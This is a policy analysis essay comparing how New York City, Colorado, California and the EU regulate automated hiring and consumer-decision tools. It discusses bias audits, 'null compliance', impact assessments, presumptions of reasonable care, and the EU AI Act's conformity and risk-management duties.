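The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid biased tools. But applicants have to look for the audits on individual company websites, because the city has no central repository. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported in September 2023 that a legal publication had found only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. *Null Compliance*, a Cornell-led study, had already found reports from 14 employers by early August.

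That autumn, Wright and colleagues ran a larger search, training 155 students to act as job seekers and look up 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

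The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs. It also included employers whose audits the team had already found in its first search, which would tend to raise the count.

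Students described the search as frustrating. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, often next to privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Null compliance

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. That doesn't follow, which is why Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance". It describes what the public knows and does not accuse the employer of anything. A missing report can have at least seven explanations:

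1. The employer doesn't use a tool of this kind.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but has decided that publishing the results is too risky.
6. It has an audit and sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere that is hard to find.

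The first is lawful. The second and fifth are violations if the tool is covered, and so is the fourth if the employer uses the tool while waiting. Employers may send notices by email, but they must still post the audit summary on a website. Posting it on a hard-to-find page probably breaks the rule that it must be "clear and conspicuous".

The third explanation causes the most trouble, because coverage depends on how the employer uses the tool. Two companies could buy the same CV-scoring software. If one gives the score more weight than anything else, it needs an audit, while the other can argue that it doesn't need one because it gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating. Someone who applied to both would get the same score and couldn't tell how much weight each company gave it.

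Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may all have been right, but the law gives outsiders no way to challenge their answers. Researchers also can't calculate what share of covered employers comply, because they don't know how many the law covers.

Wright and colleagues would broaden the definition of a covered tool to include any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues suggest making employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. Registration would solve the problem of finding audits, but employers that consider their tools exempt would still not register, a problem that only the broader definition addresses.

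### Why an employer may prefer not to know

An employer that breaks the law for a whole year faces a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500, assuming one $1,500 violation per day. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case or a private lawsuit could cost much more, and that a published audit could help the other side win. Nothing in the law stops the other side from using an employer's own audit against it.

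Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that paid $365,000, less than a year of the city's maximum fines, to settle with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. (An audit under Local Law 144 would not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't cover age.) But publishing an audit can still be more expensive than skipping it, depending on how likely each cost is. Suppose an employer sees a 2% chance that the city will impose the full $547,500 for a missing audit. The expected cost of skipping the audit is then about $11,000. If publishing a low ratio adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000, plus the auditor's fee.

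Coglianese and Lazer described this incentive for firms in general. An employer under Local Law 144 can avoid learning about a disparity by declaring its tool exempt. It can also commission the audit and decide whether to post the results after seeing them.

There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below the four-fifths (0.8) line. Yet in the 13 distinct reports that the Cornell-led team analysed, only nine of 386 ratios were below it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

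Selective publication would explain this pattern, but so would faulty measurement, and Wright and colleagues say that their data can't prove either. In the larger collection, however, more than half of the audits include a low ratio. This is compatible with the smaller sample, where a typical report contained about 30 ratios, so the nine low ones could be spread over as many as nine of the 13 reports. Still, many employers and vendors published a figure that a plaintiff's lawyer might use against them.

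*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. If federal agencies follow the memo, a low impact ratio is less likely to lead to a federal investigation. Private lawsuits continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination.

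### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

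The auditors did not establish that the 17 potential violations had taken place, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. They called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants most need a regulator in these cases, because they can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. A complaint is also supposed to include the tool's name and type. The department was therefore in much the same position as the Cornell students.

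DCI Consulting reports that the department committed to adopting most of the audit's 13 recommendations. The firm carries out bias audits and gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, but other sources confirm that the department has changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, says that Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026, has more money and staff than before and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

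WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department can use that power under Local Law 144, it could demand records of how an employer weighs a score, which a search of the employer's website cannot reveal. So far there is more evidence of new enforcement capacity than of enforcement cases. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and publicly reported penalties remain hard to find. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

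### What a wider audit found in Barcelona

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still measure only the tool. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed applicants through a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency. Staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then choose a shortlist by hand and send it to the employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

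Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. Disparities appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the shortlisting data by type of job and by age. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men were shortlisted, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 and 1.01 for lower-paid jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, it was 0.77.

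People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data. Comparing selection rates cannot reveal this gap, because a selection rate cannot be calculated for a group with no applicants in the data. These people may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. TalentClue had not told the agency how it matched or ranked people. So the study can't show how much of any gap came from the software, the staff or the mix of candidates. It also had no data on qualifications or experience, and gender was missing from 24% of the records. The same person can appear in many pairings, so the statistical tests may make the results look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a company that sells audits, and recommends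 continuous monitoring, which such a company could provide.

Galdón-Clavell goes a little too far in concluding that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. A New York audit would cover the stage where the tool selects people, not only final hires, and would break the results down by race as well as sex. But it would not have to separate full-time from part-time jobs, or well-paid from badly paid ones, and it would not cover age. The main lesson from Barcelona, that pooling different jobs can hide a gap in the better ones, therefore applies to New York too.

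The same paper overlooks the problem of null compliance. It cites the Cornell-led study as finding that only 5% of "covered employers" had posted audits, but the study's main point was that nobody knows which employers the law covers.

### What the law achieved

Before Local Law 144, there was almost no public data on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. By November 2024, 31 organisations had posted audits of tools from 22 vendors, and Gerchick and colleagues had compiled the results in an open dataset. Some of the figures are poor, but researchers discovered this because the law required employers to publish them. The dataset is also hard to keep complete. Some employers and auditors overwrote the first year's online report with the second, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

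The law also created a market for auditors. Eleven firms produced the audits in the dataset, and they have had to work out how to define a comparison group and handle missing data. Employers and vendors pay them, and experiments in other fields suggest that this affects what auditors report. Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, so New York's experience may be useful beyond hiring.

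It is much harder to say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. They have a little evidence for this, since one company told them that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether its New York applicants are better off depends on how fairly its recruiters choose, and no law requires the company to publish impact ratios for its recruiters' decisions.

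## Colorado and California: company assessments of automated decisions about consumers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much broader than New York City's law, which covers one kind of decision and requires one kind of number. The Act would have required companies to write a yearly assessment of any AI system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care, but the legislature replaced it before anyone enforced it. California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require a similar document. In both designs, the company keeps the assessment in its files, and officials read it only if they ask for it.

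### What is left of Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before then, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. In August 2025, legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, as Werner noted in an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), but left it largely intact.

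The AI developer xAI then sued, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the whole Act from January 1, 2027. That left six months in which the old duties were formally law, but only the attorney general could enforce them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not do so that summer. Colorado therefore has no compliance record to study.

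| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Includes how the developer tested for discrimination | Uses, training data, known limits and instructions |
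| Notice to the person affected | Before the decision, with reasons if it goes against them | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days if it goes against them |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Legal effect of compliance | Presumption of reasonable care | No defence under any other law |

Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes still apply alongside the new law. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. Companies must also keep records for three years.

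The 2026 law defines human review more strictly than the 2024 Act did. The reviewer needs training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". Staff at the invented lender, who confirm almost every refusal, would struggle to meet that definition. But a review happens only when someone asks for one, and it covers only one case. The 2024 Act would have required someone to look for a pattern across all the applicants, which might have revealed the lender's problem with seasonal workers.

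Enforcement in Colorado will be modest. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general must also write rules by January 1, 2027, and has scheduled a hearing on a draft for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). A lawsuit could still delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

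### How the 2024 Act would have worked

The Act's central duty was to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age, sex or disability. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, and it means doing what a careful company would have done in the circumstances. A company could therefore discriminate without breaching the duty if a careful company would also have missed the risk.

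The developer had to give each deployer a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, and an account of how it had evaluated the system for discrimination. The Act suggested providing this information through model cards and dataset cards, which had been voluntary engineering practices. Deployers need the information because they usually can't see how a system was built, as when an employer buys CV-ranking software from a vendor. However, developers could withhold trade secrets, so the employer's assessment might have lacked information that the employer had no way to get.

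The deployer then had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, benefits and context of use;
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it;
- the data going in and the outputs coming out, including any data used to customise the system;
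- the metrics for judging performance, and the system's known limitations;
- what the deployer told consumers, and how it monitored the system after launch.

This list is more demanding than New York's table of ratios because it requires an explanation and a response. It is also less strict, since the deployer chose the metrics, the Act set no pass mark, and each item was due only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". One assessment could cover several comparable systems.

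Separately, the deployer had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination, and to post on its website a summary of the types of system it used and how it managed the risks. The full assessment was private and exempt from the state's open records law. The attorney general could demand it, but had to allow up to 90 days for delivery.

### The presumption of reasonable care

If the attorney general sued a company that had done all this, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care.

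A presumption is a rule of evidence under which, once one side proves a first fact, the court must accept a second unless the other side brings evidence against it. In Colorado, a company that proved it had complied with the Act's requirements was presumed to have been careful. The presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still win by proving carelessness. Read literally, the condition was circular, because the section the company had to comply with included the duty of care itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, treats the condition as a list of specified steps.

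How much this helps a company depends on which of American courts' two main kinds of presumption applies. One kind requires the opponent only to produce some contrary evidence, after which the presumption has no further effect. The other requires the opponent to persuade the court that the presumed fact is false. A state that sues a company for carelessness normally has to prove the carelessness anyway, so the first kind adds very little, and even the second adds less than the word "presumption" suggests. No court ever had to decide which kind Colorado had created.

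Suppose that most of the invented lender's seasonal applicants are Hispanic, so that refusing them raises a question of ethnic discrimination, but the lender's file covers only sex and age. The attorney general could have argued that the file omitted a foreseeable risk, so the lender never complied and gets no presumption. The lender would have replied that it doesn't record ethnicity and had to report only what it reasonably knew. Alternatively, the attorney general could have accepted the presumption and rebutted it with the analyst's proposal for a trial, which the manager refused to fund. That would have been strong evidence, but it exists only because an analyst noticed the problem, and a lender where nobody looked would have had no such proposal on record.

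There is still a good case for the presumption. It offered companies a benefit to offset the kind of legal risk that New York employers run when they measure their tools. It also gave small companies some idea of what "reasonable care" meant in practice, which the phrase alone doesn't. The required steps went well beyond filling in one form, since they included consumer appeals, yearly reviews and reporting any discrimination the company found. The presumption applied only when the attorney general sued under the Act, so it gave no protection against, for example, a rejected applicant's federal discrimination claim.

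The objection to the presumption is that cursory documentation would have earned it as readily as thorough documentation, as long as it covered the required headings. Edelman warned that judges come to accept such paperwork as compliance, and the Act would have made that their starting point. The attorney general would also have had to find evidence of carelessness inside a company that wrote its own assessment and chose its own metrics.

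I'd expect the larger effect to come before any trial.

An enforcement office with little money has to choose its cases, and it is less likely to pursue a company with a complete file. A legislature could preserve the incentive to keep such files but limit the protection they give by granting the presumption only to companies that had tested outcomes for the groups at risk and acted on what they found.

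### The argument over cost

The objections that brought the Act down were mostly about its burden on business. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers, and others that feared significant costs. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. Taft doesn't estimate the costs or how many companies might leave, and the better-known estimates are for the EU's AI Act, which imposes different duties.

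Smaller firms have reason to object, because much of the cost of an assessment is the same however often a company uses the system. If an assessment cost $20,000, for example, a retailer that hires 2,000 people a year with its CV-ranking tool would pay $10 per hire, while a 60-person firm that hires ten would pay $2,000.

Colorado's 2024 Act gave small deployers some relief. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need its own assessment or risk management programme if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on any comparable assessment from the developer. It still owed its customers reasonable care and the required notices. A firm with 60 full-time employees did not qualify. Small developers did not qualify either, because the exemption covered only deployers, so a start-up selling hiring software to its first customer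 would have needed the same kinds of documentation as a large vendor.

Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that Polis spent two years urging legislators to revise the Act. The Justice Department had also challenged a provision on diversity, which the replacement law omits. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

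The compromise kept the duties that an affected person can see and use, such as notices, explanations and human review, but dropped the internal work meant to prevent harm, including the assessments. That saves companies money, but nobody can say how much protection Colorado gave up, because the assessment requirement never took effect.

### California's risk assessments

California requires these assessments under its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, 2025). They apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, whose thresholds for revenue and the amount of personal data handled exclude many small firms.

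A business must complete a risk assessment before it processes personal information in a way that poses a significant risk to privacy. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists triggers that include selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for a "significant decision", such as whether to provide a loan. Faegre Drinker (2025) adds training such technology on personal information, and systematically observing job applicants, employees or students to infer things about them. The list is shorter than in the agency's first draft but still broad, and much of it does not involve AI.

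California's assessment must weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The underlying statute's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits. The assessment is broader than Colorado's, which concerned only discrimination. But the business does the weighing itself, and it has an interest in finding that the benefits are larger.

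An employer may also be able to avoid California's trigger for automated decisions. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* advises businesses to concentrate on technology that makes significant decisions "without any human review or input". On that reading, an employer that has a recruiter look over each ranking could conclude that this trigger doesn't apply, although another trigger might. Colorado's 2024 Act would have covered the same employer because it included any system that assisted with a decision and could alter the outcome. California's narrower test recreates New York's problem of null compliance.

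The business must keep the full assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. It submits summary information and an attestation to the agency, according to *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A senior executive must certify the assessment. The business must review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

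According to Alston & Bird (2026), businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess processing that they began before 2026 and have continued. The first submissions, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027, are due on April 1, 2028. A company that launched a tool in January 2026 can therefore wait more than two years before it tells the agency anything, unless the agency asks.

### Whether a private file changes what companies do

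The Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) confirms that California businesses must hand over full reports to the agency or the attorney general on demand. Colorado's abandoned Act gave its attorney general much the same power. Whether this power changes a company's conduct depends partly on how likely the company thinks a request is.

Suppose a careful assessment costs $40,000 more than a superficial one, and the company sees a 1% chance that an official will ask for it. If the company's only motive is to avoid a penalty, the penalty for a superficial assessment has to exceed $4 million before the careful one is worth the money. At a 10% chance, the threshold falls to $400,000. Both figures hold only if the official can tell the two assessments apart, which takes time and expertise.

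However, people may write more frankly about a weakness if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read the assessment. The closest evidence is the Massachusetts survey, in which most facilities said they had acted on at least part of their private plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. But the facilities were describing their own behaviour, and using fewer chemicals can save money, whereas approving more of the people an algorithm rejects may not. A private assessment can also be disclosed in a lawsuit, so privacy isn't guaranteed, and a cautious company may ask its lawyers to write the assessment.

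California's design is stronger on this question. Colorado's attorney general would have had to use company websites, complaints and self-reports to decide whose files to request. California's agency will receive a submission from every business that says it has done an assessment, and an executive at each business will have vouched for it, which makes a false claim riskier for that executive. The agency can also use the submissions to request files at random, without waiting for a complaint. However, the submissions won't include businesses that decide the rules don't cover them.

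## The EU AI Act: risk management and technical files for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software roughly as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys, by making the manufacturer show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. The Act places most of the work on the provider, which knows how it built the system, whereas Colorado's 2024 Act would have placed the main assessment on the company using the system.

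The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring, or if it forms part of certain regulated products. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties will not apply until December 2, 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure their effect.

A hypothetical example shows how the duties fit together. A vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and its customers include a furniture retailer and a city council.

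### Is the tool high-risk?

*Article 6* of the Act (European Commission online edition) classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use in employment.

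Adding a human recruiter does not change a system's classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter. Coverage does not depend, as it does in New York, on how much weight an employer gives the score.

The vendor could still claim an exception. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does one of four things:

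- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. The ranking tool should not, because under the draft guidelines scoring or ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a specific case is more than preparation. No exception covers a system that profiles people, for example by predicting their performance at work. Splitting the tool into one module that extracts skills and another that sorts applicants wouldn't make it exempt, since modules that jointly influence a decision count as one system under the draft.

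These answers are tentative. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the draft appeared only in May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Providers also write the description of their own product's intended purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide to the draft, warns that a disclaimer in the terms of service won't protect a company whose marketing points customers towards a high-risk use.

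A provider that claims an exception must write down its reasons before selling the system, give them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. This partly solves New York's problem of null compliance, because outsiders can see which companies consider their tools exempt, but a provider that decides its tool isn't on the list doesn't register it.

The public entry has also become less informative. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an earlier copy of the list of required information, includes a "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption and the countries where the provider sells the system. The European Commission's current text of *Annex VIII* omits both. A job applicant could therefore learn that a vendor considers its tool "preparatory" without learning the vendor's reasons.

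### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Since the ranking tool is high-risk, the vendor needs a risk management system. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, describes a cycle that runs for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter reading only the first 20 names. It adopts measures to address the risks and tests the tool. After the sale, it updates the assessment with what it learns from customers.

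To test the tool, the vendor asks recruiters to read 1,000 old applications and choose the strongest 100. Twelve of those 100 applicants have an employment gap of more than a year, for example because of illness or raising children. The tool's own top 100 includes 79 of the other 88 but only 3 of the 12. The engineers remove employment dates from the data and retrain the tool. It then picks 8 of the 12, and still 79 of the 88.

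The retrained tool misses a third of the strong applicants with career gaps and a tenth of those without. Whether the vendor may sell it depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. Article 9 requires that this risk "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it does not specify who makes the judgement or how much risk is too much.

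In practice the vendor judges first. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, may later disagree, and the vendor can challenge the authority in court. Authorities will probably never review most tools, so the vendor's judgement of those tools will be the only one.

The Act does constrain that judgement by requiring the vendor to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which means choosing the threshold before testing. The tool found 67% of the strong applicants with career gaps, so it passes if the threshold is 60% and fails if it is 80%. The Act sets neither number, and a vendor that runs informal tests before writing down its threshold will know which one to pick. The sample is also so small that finding one more or one fewer of these applicants would move the result by eight percentage points.

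A stronger constraint is that the vendor must eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, before relying on other controls. It could not leave the employment dates in and print a warning in the manual, because removing them works. Canada's flat deduction for safeguards does not require measures to be taken in any order.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information the provider supplies. If the retailer's interviewers mark parents down after the tool ranks them highly, that harm falls outside the vendor's assessment.

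### The technical file and the logs

Article 11 requires the vendor to complete a technical file before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the annex with the latest changes. The table gives the main items and what the vendor might write.

| Annex IV requires | The vendor's entry |
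|---|---|
| Purpose, version and instructions for use | Ranks applicants for warehouse and office jobs; version 3 |
| Design choices, including what the system optimises | Predicts the rating that a recruiter would give |
| Origin, selection and labelling of the data | 30,000 past applications from six employers, with recruiters' ratings |
| Tests and metrics, with dated and signed reports | The 1,000-application test, before and after retraining |
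| Accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Finds 67% of strong applicants with career gaps and 90% of others |
| Risk management | Why the vendor accepts the remaining difference |
| Standards applied, or other solutions | Description of the vendor's own methods |
| Monitoring after sale | Yearly comparison of rankings with hiring results |

A file like this would be much more useful than the one the invented lender kept. Each test report must carry a date and a signature, so an inspector could discover that the vendor chose its threshold after seeing the results. The requirement to report accuracy for particular groups is also not limited to sex and age. But the vendor still decides which groups to test, and the file would have looked just as complete if nobody had thought of career gaps.

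The public doesn't see the technical file. The database entry for a high-risk system contains its intended purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, the instructions for use, and the provider's declaration that the system complies. An applicant can learn from the entry that the tool exists, but the entry doesn't have to include the test results.

Article 12 also requires vendors to build the tool so that it records events automatically. The vendor and its customers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs are harder to invent than a description because they accumulate during use and an inspector can compare them with other records. But an applicant who learns after eight months that a tool rejected them may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

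### The vendor assesses its own compliance

Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the legal requirements. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, prescribes "internal control" rather than an outside inspection for hiring tools and every other use in Annex III except biometrics. Under this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor checks its own quality management system and technical file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

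Biometric systems, such as face recognition, can face a stricter check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The provider may choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine both the quality management system and the technical file, then monitor the quality system. The body can also demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Such a body could have asked the vendor for a sample with more than 12 career gaps.

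A provider chooses and pays its notified body, as employers in New York choose and pay their auditors, but a notified body also answers to the state that authorised it.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original file are exempt.

The authorities mainly check a hiring tool after it goes on sale. They can demand the technical file and the data used for training and testing, and the source code if other ways of checking have failed. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. A national equality body investigating discrimination can also get the file through the market surveillance authority.

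### What the employer must assess

Both of the vendor's customers must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, monitor it, and tell applicants that they are using it. Only the council must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of harm to people. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, such as a furniture retailer, though they may need an impact assessment under data protection law.

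The council must describe how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how staff will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must do this before first using the tool and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The public database will contain a summary of the findings. The council can learn things that the vendor can't, such as how many of its applicants have career gaps and whether its recruiters ever look past the first page of the ranking.

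Article 27 would also cover the invented lender, which would have to name the groups its scoring tool is likely to affect. This could prompt the lender to consider seasonal workers, though it could also list only groups defined by sex and age again. The Act sets no level of assessed harm at which the lender or the council must abandon a system.

### The missing standards

The vendor still doesn't know whether finding 67% of the strong applicants with career gaps is good enough. The Act's drafters expected such questions to be answered by harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that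 uses another method has to show that it is adequate.

This resembles Colorado's presumption of reasonable care, except that technical committees write the detailed conditions. The committees can be more precise than a legislature, but they also end up deciding what harm is acceptable, and those decisions look like engineering.

The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, came out on October 30, 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The standards bodies approved the final version, EN 18286, in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on July 30. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *CEN-CENELEC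 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, gives October 14, 2026 as the date it takes effect. Providers get the presumption only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 covers an AI provider's procedures. It translates Article 17, on quality management, into controls for governance, record-keeping and each stage of a system's life. That helps the provider show that it has an orderly process for choosing and approving a threshold, but it can follow the process perfectly and still choose a threshold that is too low.

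Because the standards are delayed, a biometrics provider has to go to a notified body unless substitute specifications cover the technical requirements. The delay doesn't change who assesses a hiring vendor's system, since the vendor does that itself whether or not any standard exists.

### What changed in July 2026

The duties for uses such as hiring were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It postponed those duties and changed several others.

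| Subject | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
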